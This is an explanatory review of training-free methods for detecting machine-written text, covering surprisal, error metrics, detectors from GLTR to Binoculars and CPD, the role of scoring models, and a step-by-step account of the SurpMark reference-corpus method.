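# Training-free detection of machine-written text against human and machine reference corpora

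## What does it mean to detect machine-written text without training?

Detecting machine-written text means deciding, from the words alone, whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Teachers want to know this about essays, editors about submissions, and review sites about reviews. Unaided readers do badly at it. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) reports a test in which 35 students told real texts from generated ones with 54% accuracy, barely better than chance, even though the generators of 2019 were crude by present standards.

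A developer can make machine-written text easier to detect by hiding a statistical signal, called a watermark, in everything its model writes. Without a watermark, researchers can either train a classifier on labelled examples or compute a fixed measure of how predictable the text is to some language model. Researchers call the second approach training-free or zero-shot detection because it trains nothing.

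### Tokens, probabilities and surprisal

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Glimpse* (2024) reports that after "President", one model gave "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. To generate text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. To score existing text, software runs the model over it once and reads off the probability of each token in the text.

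The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability. A near-certain token has a surprisal close to zero, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69 (with natural logarithms). The sentence "The kettle began to sing." serves as an example here, with invented probabilities. Its first word gets no score because nothing comes before it.

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Surprisal |
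|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| began | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| to | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| sing | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The mean surprisal is 2.92. If "sing" is replaced with "boil", which has a probability of 0.50, the mean drops to 2.28. Papers often report this mean as log-perplexity. Entropy is the expected surprisal at a position before the next token is known. It is high where many continuations are about equally likely and low where one is much more likely than the rest.

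Machine text tends to have lower surprisal than human text. In their survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko attribute this to how software picks tokens. The software rarely samples from the whole distribution, because unlikely tokens are so numerous that it would pick them often enough to spoil the text. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. Human writers have no such cut-off, and *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) estimates that typical settings would rule out 8–18% of the tokens they chose.

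The model that supplies the probabilities is called the scoring model, proxy or surrogate. It usually differs from the source model, which wrote the machine text, because whoever runs a detector seldom knows the source model, and some source models, including ChatGPT, were released without a way for outsiders to score text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) justifies the substitution by assuming that language models share characteristic features because they learn from much the same mass of human writing. Researchers call the setting white-box when the source model scores the text and black-box when another model does.

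### A fixed score in place of a trained classifier

Developers train a classifier by collecting texts labelled as human- or machine-written and adjusting a neural network's weights until its outputs match the labels. The classifier can be very accurate on texts similar to its training data and much less accurate on others. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*, Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025) trained a baseline classifier for a contest on about 611,000 English texts. It correctly classified 96.2% of held-out texts from the same collections and 74.9% of test texts from new collections.

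A training-free detector has no weights to adjust. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (Luo, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a scoring model turns the text into a sequence of log-probabilities and a formula reduces the sequence to one number. A higher number counts as stronger evidence that a machine wrote the text. The simplest formula is the average log-probability, which is the mean surprisal with its sign reversed. The detector then compares the number with a threshold to reach a verdict.

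Training-free detection is attractive because a formula cannot memorise the subjects or style of a training set. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared a training-free method with classifiers that OpenAI had trained on millions of samples from its GPT-2 model. The classifiers matched or beat the method on English news, did significantly worse on biomedical writing and failed altogether on German. This is some evidence that training-free detection transfers better to new kinds of text, but it comes from the method's own developers and concerns classifiers built for one family of models. Training is still useful, since the five best teams on the English part of the 2025 contest all trained their detectors on the organisers' data and reached 82–83% accuracy on the unfamiliar test set.

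### How to count the errors

Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags as machine-written. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts that it flags. Changing the threshold so that the detector flags more texts raises both rates.

Most papers lead with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a random machine text gets a more machine-like score than a random human text. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A value far below 50% means that the score tends to rate human texts as more machine-like than machine texts. For example, Bao and colleagues found an AUROC of 27% for entropy on ChatGPT's output.

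AUROC averages over all pairs of human and machine texts, so it hides how a detector performs at the low false positive rates that a teacher or a moderator needs. Suppose a detector scores 100 human and 100 machine texts. Ninety-five of the human texts score below every machine text, and the other five, say legal boilerplate, score above every machine text. The AUROC is 95%. But a threshold that flags at most one human text must be above the scores of four of those five, and therefore above every machine text, so the TPR at 1% FPR is zero.

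A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few machine texts at a low false positive rate (FPR). In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) tested a simple statistic on short stories. It had an AUROC of 86% but caught only 10% of machine texts at an FPR of 1%. A variant of their own detector had an AUROC of 99.7% on one dataset, but caught 0.3% of machine texts at an FPR of 0.01% and 32% at an FPR of 0.1%. They conclude that AUROC alone is inadequate and instead report the true positive rate (the share of machine texts caught) at an FPR of 0.01%.

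That stricter figure is unreliable when there are few human texts. One of their plots shows 2,500 human news texts, and 0.01% of 2,500 is a quarter of a text. On a set that small, the figure is the share of machine texts that look more machine-like than every human text, so one unusual human text can lower it sharply. Many papers in this field test on 150 human texts per dataset, where even 1% FPR is only one or two texts.

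### From GLTR to Binoculars

GLTR, a visual tool from 2019, left readers to decide whether a text was machine-written. It coloured each word by its rank in the scoring model's predictions, with green for the ten most likely words, then yellow, red and purple for progressively less likely ones. Generated text was mostly green and yellow. Students' accuracy in detecting generated text rose from 54% to 72% when they could see the colours.

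DetectGPT (January 2023) automated the verdict by comparing a text with slightly rewritten versions of it. A second model blanks out about 15% of the words and refills them, repeating this about a hundred times, and the detector checks whether the scoring model assigns the original a higher probability than the rewrites. Machine text usually scores higher than its rewrites, while human text may score higher or lower. In tests by Mitchell and colleagues on fake news articles generated by a 20-billion-parameter model, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 95%, up from 81% for the best earlier training-free method.

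*DNA-GPT* (2023), by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, detects machine-written text by regenerating part of it. As *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) summarises the method, it cuts a passage at the midpoint, has a language model write a new second half, and measures how much the new half and the original overlap in short word sequences. A large overlap suggests that a machine wrote the passage. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) later tested a rewriting version and got quite poor results unless the generator had stayed close to its most likely tokens. It attributes these results to a setup that differed too much from the intended one.

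Both methods are slow, because every text under test calls for fresh text from a model. Fast-DetectGPT (October 2023) removed most of that cost. It leaves the passage as it stands and draws alternative tokens at each position from the distribution that the model has already computed there. The score is

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

where $\log p(x)$ is the log-probability of the passage, and $\tilde{\mu}$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity over the alternatives. Human texts score around 0 and machine texts around 3. In a speed test that took DetectGPT 22 hours, Fast-DetectGPT needed four minutes. It was also more accurate, with an average AUROC of 93% against 72% on output from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Replacing the source model with a surrogate cost little on five older open models, where the average fell from 98.9% to 96.8%.

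Binoculars (January 2024) addresses what Hans and colleagues call the capybara problem. If GPT-4 is asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, its answer is full of words that are likely given the request but very unlikely without it. The detector has only the answer, so the text has high surprisal and looks human. Binoculars therefore divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by its "cross-perplexity", the average surprisal that this model's next-token predictions would have under a closely related second model. The capybara passage had a higher log-perplexity than the average human text, but its ratio was 0.73, well below the 0.901 cut-off under which text is classified as machine-written.

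Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars use similar formulas to test whether a text is more predictable than expected from its context. When Fast-DetectGPT uses one model for both sampling and scoring, the numerator of its score is the expected surprisal minus the actual surprisal. Binoculars takes a ratio of nearly the same two quantities.

Neither works as well on newer source models. Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at an FPR of 0.01%, but missed 58% of 129 texts that Hans and colleagues obtained from GPT-4 in March 2024. Chen and Khisti (2025), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, ran the older detectors on output from GPT-5-Chat. DetectGPT, DNA-GPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars all scored between 43% and 55% AUROC, which is about chance. These figures probably understate what the older detectors can do, because the default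 scoring model was GPT-2 Large, from 2019, and most of them improved with a stronger one.

### Three things that papers call a "reference"

Every one of these methods compares the text with something, and the literature uses the word "reference" for at least three different somethings.

The reference can be a **language model**. Hans and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT with a "reference" model, which draws the alternative tokens, and a scoring model, which rates them. In a looser sense, the scoring model is the reference for every training-free detector, since text is always predictable relative to a particular model.

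Some detectors generate **variants of the text under test**. DetectGPT rewrites the text, and DNA-GPT generates new second halves for it. The detector uses these variants only for that input, then discards them. In *Training-Free LLM-Generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call such methods distribution-based, and they call methods that use only the scores of the text itself sample-based.

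A reference corpus is a fixed collection of texts of known origin. Chen and Khisti's detector, SurpMark, summarises 300 human and 300 machine texts once, then compares every new text with the two summaries.

Chen and Khisti use "reference" in both senses when they compare how much work detection methods require. They count 2 references per test text for SurpMark, 10 for DNA-GPT and 100 for DetectGPT. SurpMark's references are corpus texts that serve for the whole test set, while the others are variants that a model must generate again for each new input. The comparison is a fair measure of work, but the two kinds of reference fail for different reasons, because a corpus may differ from the input in subject and style, while fresh variants share both by construction.

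### The reference behind the threshold

Mitchell and colleagues define zero-shot detection as detection without access to human-written or generated samples. But their algorithm needs a decision threshold, which its formula does not supply. They get a value slightly below 0.1 by plotting scores for human and machine texts from four datasets and looking for the point that separates the two groups. Bao and colleagues write that the threshold should balance false and true positives, which requires texts already known to be human-written or machine-written.

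Hans and colleagues are the most explicit about how they set their cut-off. In their abstract they report accuracy "without any training data", and in an appendix they explain how they arrived at a cut-off of 0.901. They took the training portions of six collections (news, creative writing, student essays, two further news sets and biomedical abstracts), each half human and half machine, and chose the value that classified the most texts correctly. For tests on the first three collections, they set the cut-off using only the other three. They call these collections their "reference datasets".

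So a detector without a corpus in its formula still needs one to set the threshold for its verdicts. A single threshold is far harder to overfit than the weights of a neural network, and a good formula needs only a loose fit. Still, the exact threshold matters for texts that score close to it. When Hans and colleagues ran DetectGPT on the capybara passage, it scored 0.14, which counted as human because their threshold for that detector was 0.17. Under the threshold of about 0.1 that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, the same score would have counted as machine. The two teams used different scoring models, so the scales may not match exactly. This adds to the difficulty, because a threshold is set for one scoring model and one set of known texts and can't be assumed to work for others. Likewise, an FPR of 1% holds for the human texts on which it was measured and is a guess for other writers.

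Known texts can also be used to choose a detector's settings. Mitchell and colleagues tried three lengths for the blanked-out spans on held-out news articles and kept the best. Bao and colleagues chose their surrogate scoring model because it performed best of three.

Training-free and trained detection therefore differ in degree. A formula such as mean surprisal needs one number from labelled texts. SurpMark needs the boundaries between its levels of surprisal, a table of transitions for each of its two corpora, and a threshold. It adjusts no network weights, and Chen and Khisti present it as a way to avoid training a classifier, but all of those quantities depend on the reference texts.

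## Which patterns of predictability separate machine text from human text?

Average surprisal, the simplest training-free score, still detects text from some older models. Using GPT-2 Large as the scoring model, Chen and Khisti got an AUROC of 94% on texts by Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023, but only 50% on texts by GPT-5-Chat, which is no better than random guessing. Both figures are averages over news, stories and Wikipedia passages.

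Detecting machine text by average surprisal requires assuming that it is more predictable than human text. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on eight source models, with Falcon-7B as the scoring model. It held for GPT-OSS-120B, with an AUROC of 78%. For the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC was 3%, which means that average surprisal separated its texts from human ones almost perfectly, but the machine texts were the less predictable ones. Over all eight models together, the AUROC was 43%. A few known texts by GPT-OSS-20B would show that the score's sign needs flipping for that model, but a fixed formula doesn't use such examples.

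For GPT-5-Chat, however, flipping the sign does little to improve detection on news and Wikipedia passages, because its average there is so close to the human average. Detecting text from such a model requires something other than the average.

### What the order of surprisal adds

Two invented texts have nine tokens each. Every token is either predictable (L, surprisal 0.5) or surprising (H, surprisal 6).

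- Text A: L H L L H L L H L
- Text B: L L L L L L H H H

Texts A and B each have six L's and three H's, so both have a mean surprisal of 2.33, and no statistic that ignores order can distinguish them. But a predictable token follows every surprising one in text A and none in text B.

Chen and Khisti measured how much of the difference between human and machine text is of this second kind. They sorted surprisals into a few levels, from predictable to highly surprising, and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between human and machine text, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. They computed it separately for the share of tokens at each level (the marginal distribution) and for how often one level follows another (the transitions).

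| Source model | Texts | Marginal divergence | Transition divergence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | News | 0.00180 | 0.00228 | 1.27 |
| GPT-J-6B | Wikipedia | 0.00358 | 0.00392 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | News | 0.00030 | 0.00160 | 5.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Wikipedia | 0.00052 | 0.00150 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5-Chat | News | 0.00006 | 0.00170 | 29.97 |
| GPT-5-Chat | Wikipedia | 0.00024 | 0.00100 | 4.17 |

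For GPT-J-6B, an older open model, the order of the predictability values adds little information beyond their levels. For GPT-5-Chat on news (the XSum collection of BBC articles), nearly all the remaining difference between machine and human text is in the order.

The ratio of 30 is high because the marginal divergence fell much more than the transition divergence. Between GPT-J-6B and GPT-5-Chat on news, the marginal divergence fell by a factor of 30 and the transition divergence by a quarter. On Wikipedia passages, the transition divergence fell by about three quarters, so order, too, is a weaker signal for the newer model. Because the marginal divergence in the denominator is only 0.00006, a slightly different sample of texts could change the ratio substantially.

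AUROC better shows how much the order of surprisal levels helps detection in practice. Chen and Khisti ran SurpMark with the levels alone and then added the transitions between them. The transitions raised AUROC by 1 to 2.3 points for GPT-J-6B. For GPT-5-Chat, they raised it from 56% to 84% on news, from 55% to 69% on Wikipedia passages, and from 78% to 82% on stories. Average surprisal scored 62% on the same stories, so most of the improvement over it came from using the whole distribution of surprisal instead of the mean, and the rest came from the order.

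### Recovery after a surprising token

Chen and Khisti emphasize a pattern they call recovery, in which language models tend to follow a highly surprising token immediately with a highly predictable one, more than people do. The same comparison, which uses five levels of surprisal, also shows that machine text jumps more often than human text from predictable tokens straight to highly surprising ones.

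These are largely the same finding. If human and machine text contain the same share of highly surprising tokens, as is nearly true for GPT-5-Chat on news, but the machine's come in runs less often, then more of the machine's must follow a more predictable token. Machine text then looks like text A above, with isolated surprising tokens, while human text has more stretches like the end of text B.

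The cause is less clear. Chen and Khisti attribute recovery to "perplexity minimization", the training of models to make text predictable, but do not test this explanation. Some recovery occurs in all writing, because the first piece of a rare name is surprising and the remaining pieces usually are not. Machine text therefore differs in how much recovery it shows, and a detector needs a measure of how much is normal for human text. SurpMark gets this from its human and machine corpora.

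### Lastde and the assumption that people fluctuate more

Researchers had looked for patterns of predictability before SurpMark, usually starting from the idea that human writing is more uneven than machine writing. Xu and colleagues treat a text's log-probabilities as a time series and measure how abruptly it changes direction. Their detector, Lastde, works in five steps.

1. It smooths the series by averaging over runs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 tokens, which gives five versions of it (five "scales").
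2. It slides a window of three values along each version.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between each window and the next. This is 1 when the two windows have the same shape and lower when the shape changes.
4. It sorts the similarities into narrow bins and computes the entropy of the result. With $\varepsilon$ bins and a share $P_i$ of the similarities in bin $i$, this "diversity entropy" is $-\frac{1}{\ln \varepsilon}\sum_i P_i \ln P_i$. It runs from 0 for a steady series to 1 for a very varied one.
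5. It divides the average log-probability of the text by the standard deviation of the five entropies.

The sentence about the kettle in the previous section has surprisals of 6.91, 3.00, 0.11, 3.91 and 0.69, which form three overlapping windows of three values. The similarity is 0.58 between the first and second windows and 0.18 between the second and third. The surprisals are very uneven, though five tokens are far too few to compute an entropy from.

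The last step makes the link to human unevenness rather indirect, because the denominator measures how much the amount of fluctuation varies across the five scales, not the amount itself. Xu and colleagues report that human texts generally score lower than machine texts, and they justify the choice by its results.

Those results were good on the models of the time. In Chen and Khisti's tests on nine open source models, average log-probability alone scored an AUROC of 78% and Lastde 86%. A variant called Lastde++, which also compares the text with 100 sampled alternatives in the style of Fast-DetectGPT, reached 90%, close to SurpMark's 91%.

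But on GPT-5-Chat's stories, Lastde scored 31%. Its numerator alone scored 62% with the same scoring model, so the denominator must have shifted the scores in the wrong direction. The recovery pattern suggests a possible reason. If a source model produces as many surprising tokens as a person but spaces them out, the predictability of its text will vary more from one token to the next, which violates the assumption behind Lastde.

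### Spectral energy measures spread, not order

SpecDetect (2025) uses a Fourier transform, a signal-processing tool, to break a text's series of log-probabilities into slow and fast waves, then adds up their energy. Low total energy counts as evidence that a machine wrote the text. In August 2026, Luo and colleagues published an analysis of why this works.

They start from the tokens that a scoring model considers unlikely. At each position they divide the vocabulary into a head, the tokens that nucleus sampling would keep at a total such as 90%, and a tail, which is everything else. Let $h$ be the share of tail tokens in human text and $m$ the share in machine text. If tokens in the head have mean log-probability $\mu_{head}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{head}$ in both kinds of text, and likewise for the tail, then the human variance exceeds the machine variance by

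$$\Delta\sigma^2 = (h - m)\left[\sigma^2_{tail} - \sigma^2_{head} + (1 - h - m)(\mu_{tail} - \mu_{head})^2\right]$$

Suppose 15% of human tokens and 8% of machine tokens fall in the tail, the variance is 4 in the tail and 1 in the head, and the head and tail means are 6 apart. In this invented example, the gap between the variances contributes 0.21 to the difference in total variance between human and machine text, and the gap between the means contributes 1.94. Nearly all of the difference comes from the distance between ordinary and rare tokens, combined with people using rare tokens more often.

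Under Luo and colleagues' definition, the energy of a text of $N$ tokens is $N$ times its variance, by Parseval's theorem. The kettle sentence has an energy of about 29.8.

Total spectral energy is also 29.8 for the same five values in any other order, so it cannot distinguish text A from text B, even though it was proposed as a measure of fluctuation. Unlike average surprisal, it also reflects the spread of the values. The identity also means that longer texts have more energy whoever wrote them, so a threshold set on texts of one length does not work for texts of another length.

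SpecDetect assumes that people choose unlikely words more often than machines do. Luo and colleagues checked this using GPT-J-6B as the scoring model. They found clearly more unlikely tokens in human stories and forum answers than in the machine versions, and a smaller gap in news. Their main tests used machine text from a single model, Llama-2-13B. On that text, SpecDetect was weak at 30 words and improved up to 150, because a short text may contain hardly any unlikely tokens. It got worse as they loosened the sampling settings. At temperatures above 1.2, where the model picks unlikely tokens much more often, machine text could become more variable than human text, and the score then indicated the wrong source.

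A further comparison tested whether spectral energy provides information that average log-probability does not. On stories, a single common factor accounted for 84% of the variation in scores across all the detectors compared. A second factor, which separated SpecDetect from the detectors based on averages, accounted for 9%. The spread of surprisal is therefore a separate but small signal, at least for this source model.

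### Taking the context away

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, test more directly whether order matters by shuffling the text and scoring it again. Their detector, Luminol, shuffles the sentences within each paragraph and leaves the paragraphs in place. If the whole text is one sentence, it shuffles the words. It then computes the perplexity (the exponential of mean surprisal) of the original, $p$, and of the shuffled version, $p_{shuf}$. From these it derives five numbers: the sum, the difference $p_{shuf} - p$, the ratio $p_{shuf}/p$, the logarithm of the ratio and the percentage change.

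The idea is that a language model writes one token at a time without an overall plan, so its text is coherent locally but depends heavily on the exact order. People write with an intention and vary more from sentence to sentence, so their text should depend less on sentence order. The perplexities of machine texts do cluster more tightly than those of human texts before the sentences are shuffled, and spread more widely afterwards.

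Luminol classifies a text by comparing its five numbers with the values typical of human and machine writing. La Cava and Tagarelli fit a probability curve to each number, separately for human and machine texts in each subject area. For each number in a new text, Luminol picks the class whose curve makes that number more likely, then gives the text the label picked most often. They call the method zero-shot, but like SurpMark it depends on labelled texts of both kinds.

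On RAID, a collection with eight kinds of writing and eleven source models, Luminol wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts and missed 3.1% of machine texts, compared with 0.5% and 1.7% for Binoculars. Neither detector is clearly better, since a different threshold could trade one error for the other. Luminol did worst on scientific abstracts, where it missed 15% of machine texts, mostly from one family of models.

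Part of Luminol's accuracy may come from ordinary low surprisal rather than from the shuffling. All five numbers depend on the original perplexity, so a text that starts with low perplexity will tend to have a high ratio. The five votes are also not independent, because the ratio, its logarithm and the percentage change are the same quantity on different scales.

Tang and colleagues leave the text intact and instead hide most of it from the scoring model. Their detector, Context Perturbation Discrepancy (CPD), scores each token twice, once with everything before it ($p_t$) and once with only the preceding token ($q_t$). The gain from the earlier context is $\log p_t(x_t) - \log q_t(x_t)$. From this CPD subtracts the gain that the scoring model would expect at that position, averaged over all the tokens that might have come next:

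$$\delta_t = \log\frac{p_t(x_t)}{q_t(x_t)} - D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)$$

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, equals that expected gain. CPD adds up $\delta_t$ over the text and divides the sum by the standard deviation it would have if the scoring model had generated the tokens.

On GEN, one of their three benchmarks, human texts had an average CPD score of 0.06 and machine texts 4.57. Earlier context made human-written words more predictable by about as much as expected under Falcon-7B's predictions, and machine-written words by more than expected. CPD had an AUROC of 94% on GEN and of 92% and 98% on the other two benchmarks, where average log-probability had 56% and 76%. Without subtracting the expected gain, the gain from context had an AUROC of only 58% on GEN. CPD also had difficulty with GPT-OSS-20B, the model that reversed the usual pattern in average surprisal, and caught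 only 37% of its texts at an FPR of 5%.

### The scoring model is part of the measurement

Changing the scoring model changes every number above, and can change them more than switching detectors does. Chen and Khisti tested several scoring models on texts by GPT-5-Chat. The table gives AUROC in percent. The first row comes from their main experiments, which used seven levels of surprisal for SurpMark.

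| Scoring model | Fast-DetectGPT, news | Fast-DetectGPT, stories | SurpMark, news | SurpMark, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 48.51 | 30.01 | 87.02 | 83.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 49.10 | 35.40 | 80.81 | 84.12 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 77.88 | 52.68 | 81.12 | 90.06 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 84.91 | 69.90 | 87.10 | 92.36 |

Across the three newer scoring models, Fast-DetectGPT's score on stories ranges from 35.40 to 69.90, and SurpMark's from 84.12 to 92.36. Model size explains only part of this variation, because Fast-DetectGPT's scores with the two 14-billion-parameter models still differ by 17 points on stories and 29 on news.

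SurpMark depends much less on the choice of scoring model than Fast-DetectGPT does, probably because the same model also scores the reference corpora, so its peculiarities affect both sides of the comparison. Fast-DetectGPT uses a fixed criterion for machine text and cannot adjust for those peculiarities.

But the table also shows that the gap between the two detectors on news shrinks from 39 points with GPT-2 Large as the scoring model to 2 points with Qwen-3-32B. Much of SurpMark's advantage on GPT-5-Chat's news texts therefore came from coping better with an old scoring model. On stories, SurpMark remains 22 points ahead even with the best scoring model.

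SurpMark also performs worse when the scoring model is a poor match for the model that wrote the text. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote news texts and also scored them, SurpMark's AUROC was 92% and Fast-DetectGPT's was 91%. With GPT-2 Large as the scoring model, they fell to 73% and 62%. For texts by the larger Llama-3-8B, the same change lowered each detector's AUROC by less than 3 points, so it is hard to predict which pairs of models will match.

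Even two versions of one model can give different results. When Tang and colleagues replaced Falcon-7B with Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version trained further to follow instructions, CPD's AUROC on GEN fell from 94% to 80%. The average score of machine texts hardly changed, from 4.57 to 4.62, but the average for human texts rose from 0.06 to 1.49. A threshold chosen for the first version would therefore flag many more human texts as machine-written under the second.

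**Choosing a scoring model for each text.** In *Minimizing Mismatch Risk*, Sun, Bao and colleagues (2026) find that no single scoring model is best for all texts, but that a varied pool usually contains one that suits a given text. Their system, DetectRouter, chooses a model from the pool for each text. They train it first on texts from models whose probabilities they can read, and then on texts from closed models, using the scores that detectors actually gave. They report consistent improvements on two benchmarks. The formula that scores the text is still fixed, but a trained component chooses which model supplies the probabilities, so the system as a whole is not really training-free.

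**Correcting the scoring model.** Wong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *kNNProxy*, keep one scoring model and pull its predictions towards those of the source model. They collect texts that the source model, or a similar one, has written. For each position in these texts they store the scoring model's internal representation of the context, together with the token that came next. When a new text arrives, they look up the $k$ stored contexts most similar to the current one and see which tokens followed. Closer matches count for more. This gives a second prediction, $\pi_{knn}$, which they mix with the scoring model's own, $\pi_{prx}$:

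$$\hat{\pi} = \lambda\,\pi_{prx} + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{knn}$$

The weight $\lambda$ varies by token so that the stored texts have more influence where the matches are good. Any detector that needs token probabilities can use $\hat{\pi}$.

Wong and colleagues tested this on texts by eight commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Retrieval raised the average AUROC of Binoculars from 97.4% to 99.0%, with the same pair of Falcon models used throughout. Fast-DetectGPT improved from 89.3% to 95.4%, but they also replaced its older scoring models with the Falcon pair, so retrieval accounts for only part of that gain.

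They also prove a bound on the error of the retrieved prediction. The bound is tighter when the neighbours are close and not too few, which is sensible, but it guarantees nothing because it is multiplied by the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 equally weighted neighbours, the bound is several thousand, although the error can never exceed 2.

Before averaging, kNNProxy clips very low log-probabilities at a fixed floor, because a few tokens that the scoring model predicts badly can dominate the average. SpecDetect treats these same rare tokens as characteristic of human writing. Both choices can be reasonable, because a very surprising token may be a person's unusual word or may only show that the scoring model does not know the subject, and the log-probability alone cannot distinguish the two.

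Like SurpMark, kNNProxy depends on a corpus, but it uses only machine text and uses it earlier, when computing the probabilities. A corpus on the wrong subject can supply misleading neighbours, so Wong and colleagues keep a separate store for each subject and send each text to the one that fits best.

### Human text that the scoring model has read before

Some of the human texts in a test may have been in the scoring model's training data. Training on a passage raises the probability the model assigns to it, including to odd words that would otherwise have high surprisal. This lowers the peaks in surprisal and smooths the series, so the human text looks more like machine text.

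Chen and Khisti list this as a limitation of SurpMark, since it could lead to more false positives. To rule out the opposite problem, that their detector works only because the scoring model was trained on the human texts, they used Dolly, a collection of human-written answers released in 2023. GPT-2 Large, from 2019, is very unlikely to have been trained on these answers, while Qwen-2-0.5B-Instruct, from 2024, could have been.

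With GPT-2 Large as the scoring model, SurpMark's AUROC was 93.0% on text from GPT-J-6B and 95.1% on text from GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 90.5% and 92.7% with the newer scoring model. GPT-2 Large was almost certainly not trained on the human texts, yet SurpMark did slightly better with it, so SurpMark does not need a scoring model trained on those texts.

They then measured smoothness as the average absolute change in surprisal from one token to the next, so a lower value means a smoother text. The kettle sentence has a value of 3.46. Human answers in the test set averaged 2.86 under GPT-2 Large. Under Qwen, they averaged 2.80, compared with 2.06 for machine texts.

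The human texts moved in the expected direction, but only by 0.06, less than a tenth of the distance to the machine texts. The two scoring models also differ in size and vocabulary as well as date, and one of them has had instruction training. With Falcon, instruction training alone made CPD score human texts as more machine-like. The Dolly experiment is therefore good evidence that SurpMark can work without prior exposure, but weak evidence about how much harm exposure does.

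The risk should be greatest for human writing that is old and widely copied, which includes many of the news articles and Wikipedia passages in the standard tests. This risk may partly explain why SurpMark did no better on news with Qwen-3-32B than with GPT-2 Large, although nobody has tested that explanation. A newer scoring model is probably more similar to the source models people now use, but its training data may also include more of the human texts it will score.

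## How is a text compared with a human and a machine corpus, step by step?

SurpMark reduces each reference corpus to a small table of transitions between levels of surprisal, then checks which of the two tables a new text fits better. Chen and Khisti describe it as two algorithms, one that runs once on the corpora and another that runs on every text tested.

### Building the two tables

The first algorithm needs a human corpus, a machine corpus, a scoring model and a number of levels, $k$.

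1. It runs the scoring model over every text in both corpora and records the surprisal of each token.
2. It pools the surprisals from both corpora and divides them into $k$ levels by k-means clustering. K-means looks for $k$ centres that make the squared distances from the values to their nearest centres add up to as little as possible. The boundary between two levels lies halfway between neighbouring centres.
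3. It replaces every surprisal with its level.
4. For each corpus separately, it counts how often level $j$ comes straight after level $i$, and turns the counts into proportions.

If $N_{ij}$ is the number of times level $j$ follows level $i$, the entry in the transition matrix is

$$\hat{M}(j \mid i) = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_{j'} N_{ij'}}$$

With two levels and a boundary at 2.5, the kettle sentence from earlier (surprisals 6.91, 3.00, 0.11, 3.91 and 0.69) becomes H H L H L. Its four transitions are H to H once, H to L twice and L to H once. Two of the three transitions from H go to L, so the entry for H to L is 2/3.

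Both corpora use the same boundaries between levels, so each level covers the same range of surprisal in both tables. With seven levels, a table has 49 entries, of which 42 can vary freely because each row must add up to 1. Chen and Khisti wanted a summary this abstract, with none of the original words in it, because the corpus texts cover different topics from the text under test.

### Scoring a new text

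The second algorithm runs the same scoring model over the new text, applies the same boundaries and builds a third table, $\hat{M}_T$. It then measures how far this table is from the machine table, $\hat{M}_P$, and from the human table, $\hat{M}_Q$.

The measure is the generalized Jensen-Shannon (GJS) divergence. The ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions with their midpoint. The generalized version moves the midpoint towards whichever distribution rests on more data. If a corpus has $N$ tokens and the text has $n$, the weight is $\alpha = N/n$, and

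$$\mathrm{GJS}(M_A, M_B, \alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha} D_{KL}(M_A \,\|\, M_\alpha) + \frac{1}{1+\alpha} D_{KL}(M_B \,\|\, M_\alpha), \qquad M_\alpha = \frac{\alpha M_A + M_B}{1+\alpha}$$

Here $D_{KL}(A \,\|\, B)$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(A/B)$ when outcomes follow $A$. If the text were compared directly with a corpus, the divergence would be infinite whenever the text contained a transition that the corpus lacked. The mixture $M_\alpha$ includes the text's own transitions, so the GJS divergence stays finite.

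SurpMark's score is the difference between the two divergences:

$$\Delta\mathrm{GJS} = \mathrm{GJS}(\hat{M}_P, \hat{M}_T, \alpha) - \mathrm{GJS}(\hat{M}_Q, \hat{M}_T, \alpha)$$

A text is classified as machine-written if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$, and as human-written if its score is above it. The natural threshold is zero. One passage in Chen and Khisti's appendix reverses the sign, with positive scores for texts closer to the machine corpus. This contradicts their definition, because a text close to the machine corpus makes the first term small and the score negative.

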